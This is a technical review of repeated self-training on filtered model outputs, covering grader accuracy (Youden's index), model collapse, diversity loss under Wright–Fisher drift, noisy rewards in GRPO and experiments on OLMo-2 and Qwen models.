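# Stability of repeated self-training on filtered model outputs when the selection signal is weak

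## The loop, the selection signal and the possible outcomes

Self-training is a way of getting training data without paying people to write it. A developer samples outputs from a model, keeps those that pass some check, and trains the model further on them. Repeating this process creates a self-training loop. Each pass through sampling, selection and retraining is a round, which some papers call a "generation". The grader, which many papers call the "verifier", does the checking. It can be a suite of software tests, a person, a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an output), another language model, or the model itself.

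Developers commonly use this method, and one round of it is usually called rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, lists rejection sampling among the most widely used and least documented methods for fitting models to human preferences. Developers apply it at several points in training, and successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Lambert notes that nobody has released clear details of the retraining step.

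The selection signal is the information about output quality that the grader's choices add to the next training set. It is often poor because tests miss bugs and human raters make mistakes. Two groups of researchers began studying such loops with very different expectations.

### STaR, ReST and model collapse

The encouraging results start with *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They had GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it (trained it further on this smaller dataset), and used the result to generate the next batch. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. Progress stopped once the model solved no new problems,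 because failed problems produced no training data, so they gave the model the answer as a hint and had it reason backwards. ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues published in 2023, scored outputs on a continuous scale and raised the score required for acceptance over successive retraining steps. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST to right-or-wrong grading and applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models. The resulting models outperformed those fine-tuned on human-written solutions in competition maths and programming, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that training for accuracy with STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

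The pessimistic results come from the 2023 and 2024 literature on "model collapse", whose best-known papers are by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues. These researchers trained each model on its predecessor's outputs, and over the rounds performance fell and rare outputs disappeared. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that words more frequent in the original text took longer to disappear. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes the remedy that followed, keeping some of the human data. Models that train on synthetic data alone do not always collapse, although Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still call collapse inevitable for them. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned only on model-written solutions, and their models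 improved. But they checked every solution against an answer key or a set of tests, and they went back to the original pretrained model each round. An answer key counts as real data because it comes from outside the loop, even when the solutions are entirely synthetic.

### One round, with numbers

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 maths problems, sampling eight answers to each, and 3,200 of the 8,000 answers (40%) are right. The grader accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which leaves 2,880 right answers and 960 wrong ones. The developer cannot tell them apart and fine-tunes the model on all 3,840. Of these, 75% are correct, compared with 40% of the raw samples.

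The 90% is the grader's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of good outputs that it accepts. The 20% is its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The difference between them is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

Here J is 0.7. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader with J = 0 accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate and is useless, and one with a negative J accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of training on noisy rewards around J. When errors are random, the accepted set has a higher share of right answers than the raw samples only if J is above zero. But J alone does not determine how many answers a grader accepts or what share of them are right. A stricter grader with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.05 also has a J of 0.7. On the same 8,000 answers, it would accept only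 2,640, of which 91% are right.

The stricter grader keeps 33% of the candidates and the lenient one keeps 48%, so selection strength is higher with the stricter grader. When the grader gives scores and not just verdicts, the developer can set the selection strength directly, by keeping either the best of a chosen number of answers to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers in the whole pool. These two rules can produce quite different training sets. Lambert gives a small example with five prompts and four answers to each, in which taking the best answer per prompt keeps one answer for every prompt, while taking the five best answers overall keeps two for one prompt and none for another.

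In the next round of the maths example, a retrained model that reproduced its training set perfectly would get 75% of its answers right, and the answers accepted by the lenient grader would be 93% correct. Real models do not reproduce their training sets perfectly, and the pooled figures hide differences between problems. A problem that the model gets right seven times out of eight contributes 6.5 accepted answers on average, nearly all of them correct. A problem that it gets right once in eight contributes 2.3, of which 1.4 are wrong. On a problem that it never solves, every accepted answer is wrong. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that sampling every problem equally often also biases the accepted set towards easy problems.

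The model changes from round to round, which changes the candidates, the share that passes and the mix of problems in the training set. The pool of problems and the grader usually stay the same. Even then, TPR and FPR can change, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, because both are averages over whatever the model currently produces. Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues retrain from the original model each round, so that only the data carries over, while others continue from the latest version. Singh and colleagues found that restarting from the original model made little difference on the training task but gave much better results on related tasks that the model had not trained on.

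### Two ways for a signal to be weak

A "weak" selection signal can mean either that the grader barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, or that it distinguishes them well but the loop makes little use of its judgements. The two faults can look identical after one round.

Suppose that four of eight answers are right. A grader with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45 gives a training set that is 55% right. A flawless grader gives one that is 57% right if the loop discards only the single worst answer. A developer with the flawless grader can quickly fix the problem by keeping the best four answers instead of the best seven. Discarding more of the answers that the near-random grader accepted would not help, because its verdicts hold no further information about which of them are better.

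Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, then generated 50 candidate solutions per matrix. The most accurate candidate was correct to within 1% in 60.4% of cases. When they selected candidates by the model's own perplexity, a measure of how improbable an output is under the model, the selected candidate was correct in 19.2% of cases, compared with 20.2% without selection. Perplexity was uninformative here, so selecting on it did not help find the correct solutions among the candidates.

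As an easy check on whether selection helps, Lambert suggests retraining a copy of the model on randomly picked answers under otherwise equal conditions. If the model trained on the grader's selections does no better than this copy, either the grader or the pool of candidates is providing no useful signal.

TPR, FPR and J also do not show which kinds of mistakes the grader makes. Random errors affect good or bad outputs regardless of their other features. Rad and colleagues modelled this case and, in experiments, added artificial noise to the rewards of a small model as it learned to write Python. Under such noise, a program with one subtle bug is as likely to pass as a nonsensical one. Systematic errors favour particular kinds of output. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real test suites that pass some wrong programs, and found that close to half of the leaked reward went to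 real bugs, concentrated on tasks that static analysis could predict. The overall performance gap in the same training run stayed within a margin fixed in advance, so the average did not reveal this pattern. When errors are systematic, the same kind of wrong answer appears among the model's training examples in every round, so the model can learn the error.

### Measuring the outcome

For problems with right answers, the basic measure is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, if one model always solves an easy problem and never solves a hard one, while a second model solves each half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight samples per problem, the first model stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.6%. A loop can therefore raise pass@1 while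 lowering pass@k for large k. For images, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs generated and real images through an image-recognition network and compares the statistics of the resulting features; a lower FID is better.

A loop converges when successive rounds change the model less and less, so that it settles into a stable state. Drift is change that comes from finite sampling and has no preferred direction. In the simplest case, a bell curve is fitted to some data, then repeatedly refitted to a fresh sample of the same size drawn from the latest fit. The mean wanders because each sample's mean differs slightly from the previous one, and the next round starts from the new value. Collapse is a lasting loss of either quality or diversity across rounds, so anyone using the term needs to specify which they mean.

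Papers define model collapse in different ways. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications on the subject and found eight definitions. These include any rise in error on real data, only a rise without limit, the disappearance of rare outputs, and a loss of variety until the model produces nearly the same thing every time. Two of these can occur in the same experiment for different reasons. In the bell-curve loop, the variance shrinks towards zero while the expected distance from the original curve grows without bound, and Schaeffer and colleagues show that the wandering mean causes the growing distance, not the vanishing variance. *Context Collapse* (2026), which adopts diverging error and vanishing variance as its two definitions, adds that averages over many runs can mislead and that what happens in almost every single run is more informative.

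Quality can improve while diversity falls. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training with a grader that has positive J eliminates wrong answers. The correct answer that was most probable at the start then crowds out the other correct answers. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore miss the loss of distinct solutions.

Researchers use the term "collapse" inconsistently, even for the same result. Alemohammad and colleagues retrained StyleGAN2, a generator of faces, partly on its own images. FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, so the loop converged to a worse generator. They called this collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same curve showed that collapse had been avoided, because the images had stopped getting worse. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the two groups agreed on the data but defined collapse differently.

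A loop can converge and still leave the model worse than it started. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes loops that level off below the first model's quality from loops that at least maintain it, and counts only the latter as having prevented the damage. The grader can also keep a loop at a bad result. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a regression model that retrains on outputs accepted by a biased grader. In the long run, the model's estimate moves to the grader's own estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. The grader's selectivity affects how quickly this happens but not the final estimate.

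### How online reinforcement learning differs

Much of the evidence on noisy graders comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, receives rewards, and shifts its probabilities towards the answers with higher rewards. Filter-and-retrain is closely related. Zelikman and colleagues wrote out the gradient of expected reward when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Wrong answers contribute nothing to this gradient, so following it makes the right answers more probable. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers does the same, except that it takes many steps on one batch before the model generates new answers.

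Online methods differ from filter-and-retrain in how they treat rejected answers and how often they sample from an updated model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for reasoning models, samples a group of answers to one problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The update makes the rejected answers less likely, whereas filter-and-retrain leaves them out. If the grader accepts all eight or none, every weight is zero and the problem drops out of the update. Filter-and-retrain would still train on the answers if all eight were accepted. Online methods also sample from the newest version of the model after every batch. A filter-and-retrain round draws its whole dataset from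 one fixed version, which Singh and colleagues argue takes less compute for large models.

The border between filtered self-training and reinforcement learning is blurry. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) filters and retrains in small batches, and *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) presents it as an alternative to traditional reinforcement learning, with plain supervised fine-tuning as its training step. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with online methods on maths problems with known answers, using 1,024 problems per iteration and four answers per problem. The figures are average accuracy in per cent on three maths benchmarks. Reinforce is the basic reward-gradient method, and RAFT++ adds corrections for answers that an older version of the model produced.

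| Method | Rejected answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | left out | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | left out | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | pushed down | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | pushed down | 56.3 | 28.4 |

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, learning from rejected answers helped surprisingly little. On the smaller model, plain Reinforce even did worse than RAFT, which trains only on accepted answers. They attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to the fact that it drops problems on which every answer was wrong. However, training only on accepted answers quickly made the model's outputs less varied, and the filtering methods fell behind GRPO after a fast start.

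All of this work used answer keys, which are about as good as graders get. How a method handles rejected answers should matter more when the grader is poor. If the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, filter-and-retrain loses one training example, whereas GRPO makes that answer less likely if others in its group passed.

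## What happens without useful selection

If a grader has J = 0 and its errors are random, the outputs it accepts are a random sample of what the model produced. In the earlier example, 40% of the 8,000 maths answers were right. If a coin flip decided which ones to keep, about 4,000 would remain, and about 40% of those would be right. The next model would train on the same mixture as it would without grading, but with half as much data. The smaller sample matters because, without useful selection, how fast the model degrades depends on how many samples each round passes on.

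### Why rare outputs disappear

The simplest version of the loop treats the model as a table of frequencies, one for each possible output. Each round draws M outputs from the table, and the observed frequencies become the new table. An output of frequency p fails to appear in a single draw with probability 1 − p, so its chance of being absent from all M draws is

P(missing) = (1 − p)^M

An output with a frequency of 0.001 has a 37% chance of being missing from 1,000 samples. The chance is below 1 in 20,000 for an output ten times as common, and 90% for one ten times as rare.

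An output that is missing from the sample gets a frequency of zero in the new table, and no later draw can produce it. Rare outputs tend to disappear this way, even though each output's expected frequency next round equals its frequency now, because later rounds can reverse any change except a drop to zero. The output that started at 1 in 1,000 has a 53% chance of having disappeared after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

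Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that, without useful selection, a word that fills k of the M places in a corpus eventually takes over the whole corpus with probability k/M and otherwise dies out. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for this endpoint, where the model puts all its probability on a single token.

### The Wright–Fisher model

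Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model. In the model, a population has a fixed size N, and each member of a new generation copies the gene variant of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. In the frequency-table loop, outputs correspond to gene variants and the training set corresponds to the population.

The usual measure of diversity in this model is H, the chance that two random draws differ. Its decay takes one step to derive. Draw two outputs from the new table, which came from N samples. With probability 1/N, both draws land on the same sample and cannot differ. Otherwise they land on two separate samples, which are independent draws from the old table and differ with probability H. On average, then, each round multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/N, and after t rounds

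expected H after t rounds = H at the start × (1 − 1/N)^t

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, simulated the process and matched this formula to within 0.5%.

N is the number of outputs that reach the training set, so the coin-flip grader, which discards half of the generated outputs, doubles the rate of loss. H still falls slowly. With 1,000 training samples per round, it takes about 690 rounds to halve. After ten rounds it has fallen by only 1%, although 84% of the outputs that began at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 have disappeared. Because common outputs dominate H, a developer who tracked only H would see little sign of this loss.

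### Drift in English prose

Riis ran the loop on real text with trigram models, which sample each word from those that followed the previous two words in the corpus. These models are far simpler than modern language models, but every probability in them can be inspected. In each of 12 rounds, Riis fitted a model to the current corpus, then replaced the whole corpus with text from that model.

| Author | Words in corpus | Distinct words | Distinct words kept | Three-word sequences kept |
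|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 4,013,000 | 55,000 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Jane Austen | 601,000 | 14,000 | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Charles Darwin | 356,000 | 15,600 | 40.8% | 16.5% |

Three-word sequences disappear faster than single words because all three words have to survive and reappear in the same order. When a pair of words isn't in its training data, the model predicts the next word from the last word alone, so the text stays fluent but becomes more generic. In runs that replaced only a quarter of the corpus each round, 82% to 86% of the vocabulary survived. Partial replacement slows the loss, but in Riis's model it doesn't change the eventual odds of extinction.

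Whether the loss is harmful depends on what was rare. When Riis planted spelling variants in the Austen corpus, the loop removed many of them, along with some of Austen's own rarer words. Training on generated text does not necessarily cause this loss. Riis shows that in the limit of an infinitely large corpus, where there is no sampling noise, a family of text distributions reproduce themselves exactly.

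### How estimation errors add up

Images vary continuously, so counting missing ones makes little sense. Theorists usually study a bell curve that is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, as Shumailov and colleagues did in their 2024 *Nature* paper on model collapse. With N samples per round from a curve with variance σ², the mean moves each round by an independent random amount with variance σ²/N. If the curve's variance stayed the same, the mean's squared error would average tσ²/N after t rounds. With 100 samples per round, the mean would typically move a tenth of a standard deviation each round and end up a full standard deviation from its starting point after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this as a random walk of the model's parameters.

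The width does change, though. The usual estimate of variance, which divides by N − 1, is right on average, but its errors multiply from round to round, so a loss of 50% followed by a gain of 50% leaves 75% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks towards zero in almost every run, while a few runs with very wide curves keep the average at its original value. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the median variance is a little over a third of the original.

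The error does not always grow without limit. If each round estimates the variance by dividing by N instead of N − 1, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/N per round, as H is. A narrower curve produces smaller errors, so the expected squared error of the mean levels off at σ². Increasing the sample size can also limit the error. If the sample doubles every round, the total expected squared error in the first example never exceeds twice the error of the first round.

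### Trained networks also change in a consistent direction

Neural networks do not copy their training data exactly. Gilestro compared several small networks with the Wright–Fisher prediction and found departures in both directions. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost diversity more slowly than predicted. These networks can still produce an item after it has disappeared from the data, but its frequency then reflects the network's biases rather than the original data. An image network concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster than predicted. Gilestro trained it on thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and within fifteen rounds it produced only a single blurred shape.

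Language models show a directional change too. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight open models of one to three billion parameters write a shared pool of 2,100 texts, then retrained each model on the pool, starting from its original weights. They repeated this for five rounds without filtering. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. The texts became harder to predict and often ended in chains of loosely related words, but they did not become repetitive.

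All eight models moved the same way, and two runs with different random seeds moved in almost exactly the same direction. Liu and Han call this drift, but it is not drift in the Wright–Fisher sense, because pure sampling noise would send independent runs in unrelated directions. Something in how these models learn or generate text pushes the loop one way, and a larger sample would not remove that push.

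### Diffusion models and hidden selection

The clearest account of how such a push can arise comes from image generation. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, on its own images for six rounds. They used four small datasets, including Pokémon drawings and photographs of celebrities. Every round started from the original pretrained model and used the same prompts, so damage could pass between rounds only through the images. Quality began to fall in the third round, and two or three rounds later the images were unrecognisable. Changing the learning rate, dataset size, prompts and other settings did not prevent this.

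The most important setting was the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each image. High guidance gave attractive pictures in the first round, but over repeated rounds the colours became saturated and repetitive patterns spread. Low guidance led to blur. A middle value worked best, about 2.5 for drawings and 1.5 for photographs, but it only slowed the decline.

Yoon and colleagues explain this with a model that geneticists use for traits such as height. The trait here is the amount of fine detail in an image. Its variation has an inherited part and a fresh random part, with variance σ_E², that enters every round. They treat guidance as if it discarded images with too little or too much detail. Suppose this shifts the average of the remaining images by c₁ standard deviations and leaves a fraction c₂ of the variance. The next round's variance is then c₂ times the old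 variance plus σ_E², and it settles at

σ_E² / (1 − c₂)

At that point a fraction c₂ of the variation is inherited, so a fraction c₂ of each shift carries over. The average moves every round by

c₁c₂σ_E / √(1 − c₂)

They model a guidance scale of 7.5 as keeping the 5% of images with the most detail. For this case, the formulas give a variance of about 1.16σ_E² and a shift of about 0.31σ_E per round. Unlike in Wright–Fisher drift, variety survives while the average moves steadily away from the original. Neither formula includes the number of samples, which fits the finding that larger datasets degraded too.

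The simulated curves match the measured detail well over six rounds. But nobody discarded any images, and the kept fractions are modelling choices, so the match shows only that hidden selection can explain the pattern. Either way, a loop without a grader can still select, because the sampling settings favour some outputs over others, and not necessarily the better ones.

### The OLMo-2 experiments

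Much of the early evidence for collapse, including that of Shumailov and colleagues, came from small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested whether larger ones do better. They used the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model whose pretraining text is also public. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It generated text either from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from the pretraining text. The score below is the average over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Perplexity is measured on the original pretraining text, and lower is better.

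| Model | Prompt tokens | Score, start | Score, round 3 | Perplexity, start | Perplexity, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

The average score did not rise above its starting point in any round. One figure, the 13B model's perplexity with empty prompts, improved, falling to 9.32 after the first round. This improvement is probably not real, because the same comparison shows a slight rise in the control experiments, which report different perplexities for the same starting model.

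Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter in one round of the 7B model. They generated three billion tokens and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity under the model itself. The scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 at the start. At best, the filter prevented a small drop in score. This fits Feng and colleagues' matrix experiment, where the model's own perplexity was useless for finding correct solutions.

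To check that the training recipe was not at fault, the study also ran it on a billion tokens of real text from the curated mix that OLMo-2's developers use for the second stage of pretraining. On the same set of tests, the 7B model scored 60.6 after this real text and 59.7 after synthetic text. The 13B model stayed at 65.3 after the real text but fell to 64.5 after synthetic text. It also fell slightly, to 65.1, after training on more of its original pretraining text, so a small part of the loss may come from the extra training itself. These differences are small, and the study gives one figure per condition with no measure of spread, but the direction is the same at both sizes and for all three kinds of prompt.

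Lost diversity does not seem to explain the decline, because the average similarity between generated texts had no consistent relation to the scores. Quality did fall, as judged by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It preferred the real text to the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. With 64-token prompts, the figure rose only from 79% to 84%, so a little human text at the start of each passage slowed the decline.

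### Does improvement need outside information?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains in successful self-improvement probably come from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence" into the loop. Their experiments show that a loop with almost no outside information got worse. They did not run a loop with a good outside grader, so their evidence that outside information produces the gains comes from comparison with other people's work.

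*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) filtered a code model's programs by running them, then trained the model on the programs that were accepted. The model's gains rose with the share of accepted programs that were correct. Running a program brings in information from outside the model.

But models sometimes improve without any external check on their outputs. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models improved in maths, science and coding after training on solutions they had checked themselves, with no outside teacher, tools or answer key. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved the results of six models on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, by fine-tuning each model on programs it had generated, whether or not they worked. They controlled the training data only through the sampling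 temperature, which sets how strongly sampling favours probable tokens, and a cut-off that excludes improbable ones.

Counting human-chosen sampling settings and human-written problems as external intelligence would make the claim nearly empty, because every loop has sampling settings. The OLMo-2 loop had them, plus human prompts in two of its three variants, and it still declined.

Apart from the prompts, everything in a model's samples comes from the model, so a successor trained only on those samples cannot contain more information about the original text than its predecessor did. The rising perplexity in the OLMo-2 study is therefore unsurprising. The successor could still do better on a task, because a model may have abilities that its ordinary sampling uses badly. Zhang and colleagues describe sampling followed by fine-tuning, not a long loop, so their result does not show what happens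 over many rounds.

### Early gains and later losses

Losing information can even improve a model, if what it loses is mostly noise. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) work this out exactly for linear regression in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (titled *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts* in the ICML 2026 version). The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model learns, without filtering, from fresh inputs labelled with its predecessor's predictions.

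The effect appears only when the model has more features (p) than training examples (n). The examples then cover only some of the directions in feature space. Refitting keeps the part of the old model that lies in the covered directions and deletes the rest. Noise spreads over all directions, so every round deletes a good part of it. If the true signal lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, the examples nearly always cover it, and it loses only a little each round.

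In the simplest case, the signal has strength r² and lies along a single direction in which the inputs have variance s, against 1 in every other direction. With τ = p/n − 1, the error from forgotten signal after t rounds is

B_t = r²s × (1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²

B_t grows towards r²s, the error of a model that has learned nothing. The label noise σ² mostly determines the initial value of the remaining error, V_t. Each round divides V_t by 1 + τ and adds a small amount of new error because the fresh inputs cover a random set of directions. Total error is B_t + V_t. The table shows the values these formulas give for s = 25, twice as many features as examples, and r² = σ² = 1. Round 0 is the model trained on the noisy labels.

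| Round | Forgotten signal | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |

The error falls by more than 40% over two rounds of self-training, then rises, and by the fifth round the model is worse than when it started. Wu and colleagues found the same U-shaped error curve when they trained a standard image classifier (ResNet-50) on a set of small photographs (CIFAR-10) with moderate initial noise. With more noise, the improvement lasted longer.

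This result does not contradict the OLMo-2 study. The labels in the regression loop are the predecessor's exact predictions, while a language model that samples text adds new randomness every round. The regression loop also gets some outside information, since its fresh inputs come from the real distribution and show which directions vary most. The gain depends on the useful signal lying in those directions, because self-training removes signal in low-variance directions almost as fast as it removes noise.

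The best time to stop depends on quantities that developers usually do not know, such as the strength of the signal. Wu and colleagues therefore derive a way to estimate the error at each round without a separate test set. The estimate requires the original labelled examples, so a developer who has kept only the model and its outputs cannot use it.

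## How accurate a grader must be when its errors are random

A grader with J = 0 leaves the share of good outputs unchanged on average. If J is even slightly above zero, the share rises, and in the simplest model of the loop it keeps rising until almost every output is good. This simple model makes a weak grader look more useful than it is, because it leaves out retraining errors, sampling noise and problems that the model being trained never solves.

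### How the odds grow

Suppose a share g of the model's outputs is good. The grader accepts a fraction g × TPR of all outputs that are good and a fraction (1 − g) × FPR that are bad. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a good output in the training set. If retraining is perfect, meaning that the next model produces good and bad outputs in exactly the proportions of its training set, then

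odds after the round = odds before × TPR/FPR

After t rounds, the starting odds have been multiplied by (TPR/FPR)^t. The ratio is above 1 exactly when J is above zero.

A poor grader might accept 60% of good outputs (a TPR of 0.6) and 50% of bad ones (an FPR of 0.5). If 20% of the model's outputs are good at the start, the odds that an output is good begin at 0.25 and grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. The good share is 23% after one round and about 52% after eight. It takes 20 rounds to reach 90% and 33 to reach 99%.

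The sign of J determines the direction of change, but the speed depends on the ratio. The graders in this table all have a J of 0.1 and start from 20%.

| TPR | FPR | Accepted in round 1 | Good after 1 round | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 7% | 43% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 52% | 23% | 34% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 87% | 22% | 28% | 38% |

The strictest grader is by far the fastest, although it throws away 85% of the good outputs. It takes more computation because, in the first round, a developer has to generate about 14 candidates for every training example, compared with about two for the middle grader.

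If J is negative, the good share shrinks each round. A grader with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.6 would reduce it from 20% to about 5% in eight rounds.

### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

Rad and colleagues derive a similar result for GRPO, the online method that scores each answer against others in its group. Let p be the model's chance of answering a given problem wrongly. When updates are small and sampling noise is ignored, p changes at the rate

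dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so their average rewards differ by J. GRPO divides rewards by σ, so the difference becomes J/σ. The remaining factors make learning slow when the model is nearly always wrong or nearly always right, and faster in between.

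Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, right answers die out if it is negative, and training favors neither if it is zero. In a fuller version with several right and wrong approaches to each problem, a positive J also spreads the probability left on wrong approaches evenly among them, which slows their removal.

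Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the "rate" of learning but not its "fate", as long as J is positive. They estimate that a grader with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. However, their formulas for late training imply a much larger slowdown. With a perfect grader, the error eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the grader wrongly rejects some right answers, the error falls only as 1/t. By these formulas, a grader with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25 needs about four times as many steps as a perfect one to reach a 1% error, and about 43 times as many to reach 0.01%. In the odds recursion, filter-and-retrain does not slow down in this way, because each round multiplies the odds by the same factor however few wrong answers remain.

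Grader noise can affect the final error rate as well as how quickly training reaches it. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference version, usually the one it started from. In the equation with this penalty, the error rate settles where the penalty balances the grader's signal. For positive J, that point is between zero and the reference model's error rate, and it is closer to the reference rate when the signal is weaker.

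Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as the truth and flipped some at random to imitate graders of different quality. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight answers sampled per problem and no KL penalty, and they ran each setting five times. The table gives accuracy on 594 separate problems, of which the untrained model solved about 12.8%.

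| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of change matches the theory. A slightly misleading grader destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Part of that damage may come from the length limit, since a deteriorating model can write answers that exceed it. The software gives those answers zero reward, which adds wrong rejections and lowers J further.

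The claim that models trained with noisy graders eventually match one trained with a perfect grader remains untested. When training stopped, the model with J = 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one with a perfect grader, and the models with J = 0.3 were about five or six points behind. The accuracy curves were rising, but the data don't show that they would eventually meet. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

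Of the two graders with J = 0.3, the strict one, which never accepted a wrong answer, did better than the lenient one, which never rejected a right answer. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their late-training formulas, but those formulas favour the lenient grader. The drift equation explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is about 0.19 for the strict grader and 0.44 for the lenient one, so the strict grader should start more than twice as fast. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard, which they are not. Wrong acceptances are especially harmful when most answers are wrong, and the odds recursion also favours a strict grader in that case.

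### The breakdown point of a single round

Feng and colleagues ask when one round of selection is enough. In their mathematical model, a generator assigns one of two labels to each of an unlimited number of examples and gets a fraction p of them wrong. A grader accepts correct labels at a rate φ and incorrect ones at a rate ψ, which are its TPR and FPR. A simple classifier then learns from the accepted examples. There is a breakdown point at

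p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The new classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every example if p is below p*, and disagrees with it on every example if p is above p*.

Rearranging the condition p < p* shows that it holds exactly when correct labels outnumber incorrect ones among the accepted examples. With unlimited data, the classifier learns whichever labels are in the majority. A positive J guarantees only that selection raises the share of correct labels, so if that share starts low, most accepted labels can still be wrong.

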